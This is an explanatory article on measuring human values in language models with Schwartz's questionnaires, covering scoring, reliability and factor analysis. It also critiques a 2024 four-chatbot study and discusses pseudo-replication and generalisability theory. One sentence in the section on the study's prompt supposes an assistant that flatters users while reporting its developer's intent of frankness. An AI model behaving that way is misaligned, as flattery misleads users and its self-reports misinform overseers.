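# Measuring human values consistently across language models

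## Schwartz's ten values, the questionnaires that measure them, and what makes a measurement valid

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. To find out what values show up in that text, researchers sometimes give several models a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and compare the scores. This practice belongs to psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review it at length in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use words like "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's answers, without assuming that the model feels or wants anything.

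Comparing models on benevolence requires that a score of 5 mean the same thing for one model as for another, and this can fail whatever one thinks about machine minds. An attribute that can't be observed directly, such as benevolence, is called a *construct*. Each question or statement meant to measure it is an *item*, and the items together with their instructions, response scale and scoring rule make up an *instrument*. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024) gave four chatbots an instrument that comes from the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

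### The circle of values

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Psychologists had listed such goals before, but in 1992 Schwartz added a rule for how they relate to each other. Some pairs of values can be pursued through the same action, while others conflict. Skydiving, for example, serves both stimulation and hedonism, but its stimulation conflicts with security. The ten values form a circle when compatible values are placed next to each other, with conflicting values on opposite sides.

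These definitions are shortened from Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. The rows follow the order of the circle, so the values in the first and last rows are also neighbours.

| Basic value | Goal | Parts in the refined list |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring, dependability |
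| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts likely to upset others or break social norms | Rules, interpersonal |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal, societal |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
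| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

Researchers often merge the ten values into four broader groups: self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), conservation (tradition, conformity and security), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and openness to change (stimulation and self-direction). Hedonism falls between the last two.

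The circle is meant to be continuous, like a colour wheel, so the boundaries between values are partly a matter of choice. Schwartz (1992) called the division into ten arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Seventeen appear in the right-hand column above. The other two are face (protecting one's public image), which lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

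Benevolence and conformity can both come across as plain niceness. Benevolence differs from universalism in whose welfare counts. Sitting with a sick friend expresses benevolence, while campaigning for fair treatment of strangers expresses universalism. Benevolence includes caring, which is devotion to the welfare of one's own group, and dependability, which is being someone that group can trust.

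Conformity is restraint of two kinds. Rule conformity is compliance with laws and formal obligations, such as waiting at a red light on an empty road, and interpersonal conformity is avoiding upsetting or harming people. Tradition involves deferring to an inherited custom, such as a religious fast. Security concerns safety and stability themselves, rather than the obedience that may help to produce them. The hardest distinction is between interpersonal conformity and benevolence. A person who praises a friend's bad business plan to avoid a scene is showing interpersonal conformity but may be failing to act benevolently.

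When Schwartz and colleagues proposed the list of 19 values, they acknowledged that there was little evidence yet for dependability as a separate value. The older questionnaire they re-examined had no items that could separate it from caring. Three earlier statistical studies of that questionnaire disagreed about conformity. One found the rules and interpersonal parts, one found a single value, and one found two parts that matched neither the theory nor the other results. The new list was still a proposal, and testing it required a new questionnaire.

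### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, respondents rated the importance of abstract nouns and phrases, which worked poorly with adolescents and people with less schooling. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaced the abstractions with short descriptions of people. Its versions include a 40-item form for the ten values (PVQ-40) and a revised 57-item form (PVQ-RR) with three items for each of the 19 refined values.

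Every PVQ-RR item is one sentence that describes a person by what that person finds important, without using the word "values". Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The scale deliberately has only two options that express dissimilarity, because people tend to find values in general desirable and the finer distinctions are at the favourable end.

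A closely related questionnaire illustrates the wording. Schwartz helped develop this new 20-item scale for the European Social Survey from earlier items, and Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) print it in full in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The caring item describes a person to whom it is important "to help the people close to them". The interpersonal conformity item describes someone who finds it important "never to make other people angry".

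### Scoring, and what centring does to the numbers

Scoring starts by averaging a respondent's answers to the items for each value. Suppose a respondent answers 5 to all six benevolence items, for a raw benevolence score of 5.0. They answer 3, 3 and 4 to the conformity items about rules and 4, 4 and 3 to the interpersonal ones, for a raw conformity score of 21/6, or 3.5. Their average over all 57 items is 4.0.

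The next step, *centring*, subtracts the respondent's own average from each score. Benevolence becomes +1.0 and conformity −0.5. Another respondent who answers one point higher on every item gets the same two centred scores. But a third, who also gives 5 to all six benevolence items and averages 5.0 over the questionnaire, gets a centred benevolence score of 0, one point lower than the first respondent's. A centred score measures how important a value is relative to the respondent's other values, so it also depends on the answers to every other item.

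Centring also pushes the scores into negative correlation with one another. Take ten scores and subtract their mean from each, so that for every respondent the centred scores add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance. The variance of a sum of ten scores consists of their ten variances plus the covariances of the 90 ordered pairs. If each centred score has variance v and the average covariance is c, then

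10v + 90c = 0, so c = −v/9.

Dividing by v gives an average correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. Clemans (1966) proved the general case in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* ("ipsative" scores add up to the same total for everyone). If m raw scores have equal variances and all correlate equally, every pair of centred scores correlates at exactly −1/(m − 1), whether the raw correlations were zero or strongly positive.

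The figure of −1/9 is approximate for the PVQ-RR. The usual rule subtracts the mean of all 57 items, but the ten basic values have unequal numbers of items, from three for tradition to nine for universalism, and the six items for face and humility belong to none of them. The ten centred scores therefore need not sum to exactly zero. The 19 refined scores do sum to zero because each has three items, so their benchmark is −1/18.

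People's raw ratings of the ten values tend to correlate positively. In the six samples examined in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016), the average correlation among the values ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. Centring subtracts each person's mean rating from their scores, which by itself makes some correlations negative. Mildly negative correlations between centred scores are therefore weak evidence that values conflict.

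Schwartz argues for centring because people act on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance, and because centring removes differences in how people use the scale. Without it, someone who agrees with everything would seem to hold every value strongly. Borg and Bardi reply that the average removed by centring can carry information. In survey data from 54,673 Europeans, a person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, and the correlation between that sense and self-direction fell from 0.23 to 0.11 after centring. Centring hardly changed the correlation between religiousness and tradition, which went from 0.33 to 0.30. Borg and Bardi leave open whether to centre, and the question is also open for language models. One model may average higher than another because it tends to agree with any description, or because it endorses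 more of the values more strongly, and centring removes both differences.

### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is *reliable* to the extent that repeating it, or using a parallel version, gives the same result. It has *construct validity* to the extent that evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct. If a chatbot answers "like me" to all 57 items on every run of the questionnaire, its answers are perfectly repeatable, but they provide no evidence about benevolence in particular.

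For scales with several items the usual reliability statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items rise and fall together across respondents, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the items vary independently, the two are equal and alpha is 0. When the items have equal variances and an average correlation of r, the formula reduces to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For a given positive r, adding items therefore raises alpha even if no single item is better. Three items that correlate at 0.44 give an alpha of 0.70, and six give 0.83.

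High and low values of alpha are both easy to overinterpret. Alpha can be high because three items are near-paraphrases of each other, or because some respondents tend to agree with every item. It can be low because the items cover a broad value. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the modest reliabilities of the earlier questionnaires to a deliberate policy of choosing varied items to cover each broad value. Alpha is undefined when all respondents give the same answers, because it is calculated from differences between respondents.

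No single statistic establishes construct validity. Some of the evidence is structural, such as whether the items group as the theory predicts, and some is predictive, such as whether scores forecast what the respondent later does. For language models, Ye and colleagues add *construct equivalence*, which is whether a construct means the same thing for a model as for a person. Benevolence, for example, may not, because its definition refers to people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, and it is not obvious who those people would be for a chatbot.

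### Confirmatory factor analysis, step by step

The standard structural test is confirmatory factor analysis. *Factor analysis* explains the correlations among many items with a few unobserved factors, and the confirmatory kind tests whether the data fit a grouping of items that the researcher chose in advance.

1. The researcher assigns items to factors. For self-transcendence, Schwartz and Cieciuch used 18 items and six factors: caring, dependability, three kinds of universalism, and humility.
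2. Each answer becomes a baseline, plus a *loading* times the respondent's standing on the factor, plus error. A large loading means that the item follows its factor closely.
3. Any set of loadings, error variances and factor correlations implies a table of covariances among the items.
4. Software adjusts those quantities until the implied table comes as close as possible to the observed one. Sometimes the search never settles on a solution. This is *non-convergence*, and it leaves no fit to report, good or bad.
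5. If the search does settle, the researcher checks how far apart the two tables still are.

A test of this kind needs more observed quantities than free ones. Eighteen items have 171 variances and covariances. The six-factor model has 51 free quantities (18 loadings, 18 error variances and 15 correlations between factors), which leaves 120 *degrees of freedom*. A model with three items on one factor has no degrees of freedom, so it fits perfectly by definition. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* notes this about the 19 separate scales. The three PVQ-RR items for caring therefore can't be used on their own to test its structure.

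A statistic called chi-square summarizes the remaining gap, and it should roughly equal the degrees of freedom if the model is right. Suppose that with 500 respondents, the model has a chi-square of 270 on 120 degrees of freedom, an excess of 150. A baseline model in which no items correlate has a chi-square of 3,153 on 153 degrees of freedom, an excess of 3,000. Three common indices can be calculated from these figures.

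The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the baseline's excess that the model removes, here 1 − 150/3,000 = 0.95. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) makes a similar comparison using chi-square per degree of freedom, so it penalises models that improve their fit by adding free quantities. In this example it is 0.94. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) doesn't use the baseline. It adjusts the excess for degrees of freedom and the number of respondents, giving √(150/(120 × 499)), or 0.05. Better fit means a higher CFI and TLI but a lower RMSEA. Schwartz and Cieciuch considered fit reasonable with a CFI of at least 0.90, an RMSEA of at most 0.08, and an SRMR (roughly the typical gap between observed and implied correlations) of at most 0.06.

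These calculations assume that the 500 respondents provide independent information. They also require raw scores, because the usual fitting methods use the inverse of the correlation matrix, and Clemans showed that this inverse doesn't exist when scores are fully centred. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore ran their factor analyses on uncentred data.

### How well the questionnaire works in people

The main human evidence comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who pooled answers to 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR, collected between 2017 and 2020 from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Most groups were convenience samples.

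Alpha averaged 0.70 for the 19 refined values. For the ten basic values it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the PVQ-40 in other samples. Fifteen of the 19 refined values had an alpha above 0.60 in at least 41 groups. Humility had the lowest average, 0.47, and exceeded 0.60 in only four groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that a value on the border of two regions may never yield a set of closely similar items, and they point out that the humility score can still predict attitudes and behaviour.

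The self-transcendence model, which includes benevolence, met all three fit standards in every group except for one group's CFI. The conservation model, which includes conformity, met each standard in 84 to 96 per cent of groups. The self-enhancement model fit less well, meeting the RMSEA standard in only 22 of the 49 groups until the researchers let the errors of some similarly worded items correlate. Benevolence and conformity, the two values of most interest here, therefore belong to parts of the questionnaire that work well in people. The results also supported the split between caring and dependability, which had looked doubtful in 2012.

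To check the circle, Schwartz and Cieciuch used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. With all groups pooled, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. The maps for individual groups matched the pooled map on the first dimension in all 49 cases and on the second in 40. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later tested a Chinese version on 9,590 people and again found that it measures the 19 values and the four broader groups of values consistently.

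People also agree fairly well on which values matter most. The median group ranked the two forms of benevolence highest, with centred scores of 0.79 for caring and 0.73 for dependability. Interpersonal conformity scored −0.16 and conformity to rules −0.26. A language model that ranks benevolence above conformity therefore matches most human samples in this respect.

### Three things "consistent" can mean

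The claim that value scores are consistent across two language models could mean different things. It could mean that both models have the same *level* of a value, such as a centred benevolence score of +0.8. It could refer to *ordering*, for example that both models rank benevolence above conformity, or that model A scores higher than model B on benevolence whichever questionnaire is used. Or it could refer to *relations among items*, meaning that the benevolence items correlate with one another, and equally strongly, in both models.

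A pair of models can pass one of these and fail another. If model A scores +0.9 on benevolence and −0.3 on conformity, and model B scores +0.4 and −0.8, they order the two values identically but differ by half a point on each. The ordering of models is less stable than the ordering of values, because centring preserves the order of values within a model but can reverse two models on a single value. In a worked example from Clemans, one person leads another by 58 to 50 on an attribute but trails by 23.5 to 29.2 once each person's scores are shifted to the same total.

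Across the 49 human groups, most items related to their values in the same way, but people who held a value equally strongly did not give the same answers in every group. This is a partial failure of measurement invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore judged that comparing group averages would mislead, and decided not to publish norms.

Two models might both average 5 on the six benevolence items but respond differently when the instructions change. All six of the first model's answers move up or down together, while some of the second model's answers rise and others fall, leaving its average unchanged. The second model may have no single disposition for the average to measure, which is easy to miss because the two models' original averages match.

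## The four-chatbot study in which benevolence could not be fitted

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* appeared in JMIR Mental Health in April 2024. Dorit Hadar-Shoval, of Max Stern Yezreel Valley College in Israel, and four co-authors wrote it because a therapist's values affect treatment, and the values built into a chatbot might too. They concluded that Schwartz's questionnaire could measure something value-like in a chatbot, and that chatbots differed from people and from each other.

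In August 2023 the team gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left every setting at its default, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. Each chatbot rated all 57 items ten times, each time in a separate tab, for a total of 40 runs. The team used the 49 cultural groups of Schwartz and Cieciuch as a human benchmark.

### What the prompt asked

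The PVQ-RR normally asks respondents to compare each item with themselves, but Hadar-Shoval's team assumed that a chatbot has no values of its own. They therefore told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style when interacting with people, and asked it to rate how well each item matched "the personality style the creators wanted you to have".

The researchers credit this prompt with high face validity, meaning that it plainly asks about what they wanted to measure, the values that guided the programmers. But their conclusions are about a value-like structure inside the model that shapes its output. A developer may want a frank assistant but end up with one that flatters. If that assistant has learnt from its training text how the company describes it, it could report the developer's intention accurately while its score misrepresents its behaviour.

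Research on people distinguishes their own values from the values they perceive in others. *When cultures clash*, a study of attitudes towards migrants, reworded an earlier version of the PVQ so that participants rated how important things such as success are to Dutch people. It treats the answers as perceptions of Dutch values, not as the participants' own values. By the same logic, the creators prompt measures what a chatbot's output implies about its developer's wishes.

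Hadar-Shoval's team discuss the objection that chatbots can answer in many different styles. They argue that a person can guess how someone from another culture would fill in the questionnaire and still have values of their own. That defence is reasonable when researchers ask a chatbot to play a character and then ask it to answer as itself. It is weaker here because the prompt never asks the chatbot to answer as itself.

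The wording also makes it harder to compare the chatbots with people, because the two groups received different instructions and so in effect took different questionnaires. The phrase about interacting with people narrows a question about life goals to one about conversational manner, and any polite assistant would probably score low on items about getting rich or giving orders. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original questionnaire, with a basic prompt that asks how much the person described "is like you". Comparisons among the four chatbots are more reliable, since all four received the same wording apart from the name.

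The team also tried a second, slightly reworded prompt and found highly consistent answers. They still say they did not assess robustness to prompt variation, so the check probably covers only near-paraphrases.

### Reliable scores, and where the chatbots disagreed

Cronbach's alpha, calculated across all 40 runs, ranged from 0.739 for tradition to 0.966 for stimulation, with 0.935 for benevolence and 0.871 for conformity. These are very high by human standards. The cleanest comparison is for achievement, hedonism and stimulation, each measured by the same three items in both scoring schemes. Their alphas were 0.930, 0.942 and 0.966 in the chatbots, against 0.68, 0.74 and 0.62 in the Chinese sample of Wang and colleagues. If the items have equal variances, the stimulation figures imply an average correlation between items of about 0.90 in the chatbots and 0.35 in people.

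Pooling runs from different chatbots may account for much of this gap. If one chatbot rates all three stimulation items high on every run and another rates them all low, the items will correlate strongly across the pooled runs, even if they are unrelated within each chatbot. Treating forty runs of four chatbots as forty respondents affects nearly every statistic in the study.

The team also split each chatbot's runs into two halves and compared them. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the halves agree perfectly, was 0.851, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.626 to 0.940. The team describes this as a test of the mean score of the 57 items. The width of the interval suggests that this mean is each run's overall average, which is the number that centring subtracts. If so, the result shows that the halves agree on how high each chatbot's ratings are overall, but it is little evidence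 that they agree on benevolence or conformity.

To compare value levels, the researchers compared each chatbot's centred scores with the median of the 49 human groups. All four chatbots scored higher than people on universalism and lower on power, achievement and face. All except GPT-3.5 scored higher on self-direction. Security scores were mostly lower, again with GPT-3.5 as a partial exception. The chatbots did not agree with each other on benevolence and conformity.

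Ye and colleagues cite this study and two others for the finding that language models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security. When the chatbots are compared with people, the study supports only the lean towards universalism. Both statements could still be true if a chatbot ranks benevolence high among its own values but scores below the human median on it.

The researchers also looked for the weighted combinations of the ten scores that best separated the four chatbots. Two combinations accounted for 99 per cent of the separation, so each chatbot had a recognisable profile under this prompt. Such profiles could come from the chatbots' values or from stable habits in how they use the rating scale. The researchers also found it hard to isolate the models in commercial products from the filters built around them.

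### The factor models against the study's own thresholds

To test construct validity, the team ran a separate confirmatory factor analysis for each of the ten values. They called a model acceptable if chi-square divided by its degrees of freedom was below 5 and both the CFI and the TLI were above 0.90. The last column of this table shows the result of applying those rules to the published figures.

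| Value | Alpha | Chi-square / df | CFI | TLI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.871 | 1.9 | 0.968 | 0.940 | Passes |
| Security | 0.952 | 2.1 | 0.977 | 0.950 | Passes |
| Tradition | 0.739 | 1.8 | 0.970 | 0.943 | Passes |
| Self-direction | 0.927 | 1.9 | 0.972 | 0.941 | Passes |
| Power | 0.922 | 3.4 | 0.917 | 0.845 | Misses on TLI |
| Universalism | 0.929 | 3.7 | 0.869 | 0.803 | Misses on CFI and TLI |
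| Achievement | 0.930 | – | – | – | Untestable (0 df) |
| Hedonism | 0.942 | – | – | – | Untestable (0 df) |
| Stimulation | 0.966 | – | – | – | Untestable (0 df) |
| Benevolence | 0.935 | – | – | – | No solution |

Four of the ten values pass, but the discussion in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* reports acceptable fit and high factor loadings for nine. The nine include power and universalism, which missed the thresholds, and the three values whose three-item models could not fail. The researchers cite high loadings for those three, but items that correlate as strongly as these alphas imply will almost automatically have high loadings, so the loadings mostly repeat the reliability result. Another problem is that universalism, the value on which all four chatbots most clearly differed from people, has the worst fit of the six models whose fit could be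 tested.

The thresholds were lenient. The team set aside the RMSEA because it depends on sample size, and it does tend to be too high in small samples with few degrees of freedom. But chi-square also depends on sample size. The same misfit produces a smaller chi-square when there are fewer observations, so a limit of 5 is easy to meet with only 40 runs. Applying the formula given earlier to the published figures gives an RMSEA between 0.14 (tradition) and 0.26 (universalism), while Schwartz and Cieciuch wanted at most 0.08 in people.

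A one-factor model with six items leaves nine degrees of freedom, but the study reports seven or eight. Each model therefore seems to include one or two extra free parameters, such as a correlation between the errors of two items. Tradition has only three items under the usual scoring, so its eight degrees of freedom suggest that the team added the three humility items, which might also explain its low alpha. Universalism's seven degrees of freedom are harder to explain, because a one-factor model of its nine items would leave 27.

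### The correlations and the circle

The researchers also correlated the ten values across the 40 runs and described the pattern as similar to Schwartz's model, though only part of it is. The opposing values security and self-direction correlated at −0.594, and conformity and stimulation at −0.555. Among neighbouring values, hedonism correlated with stimulation at 0.778 and with achievement at 0.746, tradition with conformity at 0.615, and universalism with benevolence at 0.453.

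Those four pairs fit best, but the circle has ten neighbouring pairs. Of the other six, three have correlations close to zero and three are clearly negative: self-direction with stimulation (−0.470), conformity with security (−0.460) and benevolence with tradition (−0.412). Benevolence and conformity, which have only tradition between them, correlated at −0.547. The study lists this correlation among the results that resemble Schwartz's model, as though the two values were opposites. Centring can't explain negative correlations this large, because on its own it would produce an average of −0.11, close to the actual average of −0.08 across the 45 correlations in the table.

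For a human comparison, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 correlation matrices covering 251,239 people and grouped matrices with similar patterns into eight clusters. They note that the theory concerns the order of the correlations. Neighbouring values should correlate most highly and opposite values least, but even opposites may correlate positively. Testing this order is fairer because it doesn't depend on how each study treated response styles.

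The chatbots do badly on it for the values of interest. Self-direction should be among the values that correlate most highly with stimulation, but it ranks eighth out of nine, ahead only of conformity. Benevolence correlates least with conformity and tradition, its neighbours on the circle, and second most with achievement, which is on the far side. Human data don't always fit the circle either. Only three of the eight clusters matched it well, and in two of those, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism lay so close together that their order was uncertain. In two clusters that clearly failed, the values split into two groups, but benevolence and conformity stayed together, as did self-direction and stimulation. The chatbots' pattern doesn't resemble either kind of human result.

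Some of the correlations were also unstable. In November 2023 the same lead researcher gave the PVQ-RR to the same four chatbots again, with 20 runs each. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models on primary care*, found almost the same correlation between benevolence and conformity, −0.542. But the correlation between self-direction and stimulation went from −0.470 to −0.084, and the one between conformity and tradition went from 0.615 to 0.048. With only four chatbots, a change in one can change a correlation a lot.

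### Eighty answers out of eighty

The August study also tested whether the chatbots' value scores predict their choices. The researchers wrote two mental-health dilemmas around values on which the chatbots differed most from people, one setting universalism against power and the other setting self-direction against tradition. Each chatbot answered each dilemma ten times, and all 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction, as the researchers had expected. They took this as further evidence that a value-like structure influences the chatbots' output.

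This evidence is weaker than the count suggests. A correlation between scores and choices requires both to vary, and here the choices didn't. GPT-3.5 was the only chatbot that did not rate self-direction above the human median, yet it chose the self-direction option ten times out of ten, like the others. Someone might also have guessed the answers without seeing the questionnaire, since respect for a patient's own choices is a familiar clinical norm. Neither dilemma involved benevolence or conformity. The chatbots' scores differed on those values, so a test of them could have shown whether their choices differed too.

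The November study came closer to testing predictive validity. In a vignette about flu vaccines, GPT-3.5 chose the power option in nine runs out of ten, while the other three chatbots chose universalism in 29 out of 30. GPT-3.5 was also the only chatbot in that study that rated power above the human median. Predictive validity requires this kind of match between ratings and choices, but this is one chatbot on one vignette. In a second vignette that set universalism against power, 38 of the 40 answers favoured universalism. GPT-3.5 also rated tradition above the human median but chose self-direction over tradition every time.

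### Two readings of the missing solution

Hadar-Shoval and her co-authors describe the benevolence result as a poor model fit and call it concerning, but strictly speaking, the model could not be fitted at all. They offer two interpretations of the result.

One possible explanation is that the chatbots may lack a robust concept of compassion. That would matter in therapy, since compassion is a core component of several treatments, including compassion-focused therapy and mindfulness-based stress reduction. But the alpha of 0.935 seems to count against this explanation, because scores on the benevolence items rose and fell together across the runs, which would be unexpected if the chatbots had answered haphazardly.

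The failure may instead have been an accident of the small sample, which the researchers say larger studies will have to check. Their own follow-up partly does this. With 80 runs, twice as many as before, the benevolence model did converge, with a chi-square ratio of 0.86 and a CFI and TLI of 1. But Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had by then allowed a few correlated errors into their models, and the runs still came from the same four chatbots.

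## What counts as one observation when the subjects are language models

Between August and November 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues increased their runs from 40 to 80, using the same four chatbots both times. This doubled the data on how those chatbots answer one particular prompt, but it added little evidence about language models in general, because the sample still included only four models.

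Surveys of people seldom raise this question, because each person normally answers once. A language model can answer the same questionnaire as many times as a researcher asks, and small changes to the request produce more answers. At least five things could count as one observation.

| Unit | What differs from one to the next | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Chance in generating the text | Would this model get the same score again from the same prompt? |
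| Prompt wording | Phrasing of the request | Does the score depend on how the researcher asks? |
| Item | Content of the question | Would other questions about benevolence give a similar score? |
| Model | Training | Do models that score high on one item also score high on another? |
| Model family | Developer, base model and training data | Does a pattern hold among models of separate origin? |

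For each question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separately calculates how much a model's answers vary over ten random seeds, how much they vary over 30 wordings of the prompt, and how much the models' average answers differ. If the differences between models are no larger than the variation from seeds and wordings, the question is a poor way to tell models apart. The paper gives no variation figure for a model that refuses to answer, because a zero would look like perfect stability.

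Running the same prompt again may not produce a new observation. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied language models that grade other models' answers, and requested each grade three times. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were exact copies, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the earlier replies and resent them. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the graders were almost perfectly consistent.

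### Whether a model resembles a person or a population

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, describe two ways to think of a model. It samples from what it learnt from many people's writing, so it might resemble a population, with each run as one member. Or it might resemble a single average individual who answers the same questionnaire many times. The choice matters because, as they point out, researchers can't validate a questionnaire on one individual. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis both require differences between respondents.

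One study assumed that a model is a population. It collected 401 runs from each of three OpenAI models, to match 401 people, and drew a temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo's answers to several items never varied, which ruled out a factor analysis of its answers.

Treating runs of a model like people makes the statistics possible, but people differ from each other in lasting ways. A sociable person will probably still be sociable next week, and such differences make answers to questions about sociability correlate. Two runs of one model share all their weights and differ only by chance and in the settings the researcher varied. Two items may correlate across runs because of the temperature, or because earlier answers in the same prompt influenced later ones. Such a correlation is evidence of how the model fills in questionnaires, but it is weak evidence that models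 differ in a value such as benevolence.

The population view suits other purposes better. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines language models as synthetic survey respondents, with about 100 respondents per model. Research of this kind needs to study the spread of answers within each model, because a useful substitute for a human sample would have to reproduce the spread among people.

To compare models on benevolence, it makes more sense to treat each model as an individual and to include more models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this by averaging each model's runs before calculating alpha, which ranges from 0.930 to 0.974. Scores from separate runs also correlate at 0.965 or more. The paper notes that this shows stability within the same 25 models, and that whether the factors would reappear in a new set of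 models is a separate question.

Averaging also helps with the noise in single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) put three items to each of 50 models twice with identical prompts. The answers matched exactly in 70.5 per cent of pairs and correlated at 0.550. For 35 other items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale, the models' averages correlated at 0.915. A model's average therefore looks much steadier than its answer to one item, though the gap between the two correlations isn't purely an effect of averaging because they come from different items.

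### Pseudo-replication and the design effect

Ecologists had this problem long before anyone had a chatbot. Ten leaves from one plant are not ten plants, and a researcher who analyses them as though they were will be far too confident. Stuart Hurlbert named the mistake *pseudo-replication*: treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values that they gave to 20 models, connect it to a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Kish's *design effect* is

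1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model. This correlation equals the share of the total variance in scores that lies between models.

The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If each run has variance σ², the variance of the sum of n runs from one model is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, with each covariance equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With independent runs it would be σ²/n, so the correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets.

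*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* uses four models with ten runs each. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same model is 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. The *effective sample size* is 40/7.3, so the 40 runs carry as much information about the average language model as 5.5 independent observations would. A standard error calculated as if all 40 runs were independent is too small by a factor of √7.3, or 2.7.

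One run per model would have given an effective sample of four, so the other 36 runs added only 1.5. Increasing the runs per model from ten to 1,000 would raise the effective sample to 5.7, which is also the rounded value of its upper limit, 4/0.7. Adding a fifth model with ten runs would raise it to 6.8.

The ten runs can still show whether Claude 2 scored higher than GPT-4 under that one prompt. For that question, the two models are not a sample from a larger population, and chance variation between runs is the only source of error. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is again 0.7, two models will typically differ by about 1.2. Ten runs of each model measure that difference with a standard error of about 0.24, which is ample precision. Didenko and colleagues cite a relevant argument by the economist Alberto Abadie and co-authors that whether to adjust for clusters depends on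 how the researcher drew the sample, and that correlation within clusters isn't enough to decide it.

### How alpha can reach 0.93 without a common trait

Pseudo-replication shrinks standard errors, and it can also produce a high Cronbach's alpha from items that are unrelated within every model.

Imagine six items and four models. Each model has its own average level, which is the same for all six items, and every answer is that level plus independent noise. Within a single model the items don't correlate, so alpha is zero. Now pool the runs of all four models and suppose that 70 per cent of the variance in each item lies between models. Any two items then correlate at 0.7, since the model averages are all they share. The formula for alpha gives

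6 × 0.7 / (1 + 5 × 0.7) = 4.2/4.5 = 0.93

The four-chatbot study's alpha for benevolence was 0.935. Differences in how the four chatbots use the rating scale could have produced a figure that high. The match with the calculated figure doesn't show that they did, because the 0.7 used in the calculation is only an illustrative value. Calculating alpha separately within each model would remove the effect of these differences.

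Another remedy is to average each model's runs and correlate the averages. This reflects the true sample size, but it leaves only four observations, and a correlation must then exceed 0.95 to reach p < 0.05. With 40 independent observations, 0.31 would be enough. The threshold is 0.40 with 25 models and 0.28 with 50. When two unrelated, normally distributed scores have only four observations, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so half of all such pairs will correlate more strongly than 0.5 in one direction or the other.

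### Generalisability theory, step by step

Alpha combines all sources of error into one term. In 1972, Lee Cronbach, the psychologist behind alpha, and three colleagues published *generalisability theory*, a method that splits the variance in scores by source and then works out how well a given study design would separate the thing of interest from the rest.

1. The researcher chooses the object of measurement, meaning whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart. Here it is the models.
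2. The next step is to list the *facets*, which are the conditions that could have been different, such as the instrument and the run. A facet is *random* if its conditions stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest.
3. Every model then answers under every combination of conditions, more than once. Without repeats, a model's particular reaction to an instrument looks the same as noise, a point that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, also teaches.
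4. An analysis of variance estimates how much each source contributes.
5. The researcher divides each error component by the number of conditions that the design averages over, and calculates the coefficient.

For a design with instruments and runs, the *generalisability coefficient* is

G = S / (S + I/nᵢ + E/(nᵢnᵣ))

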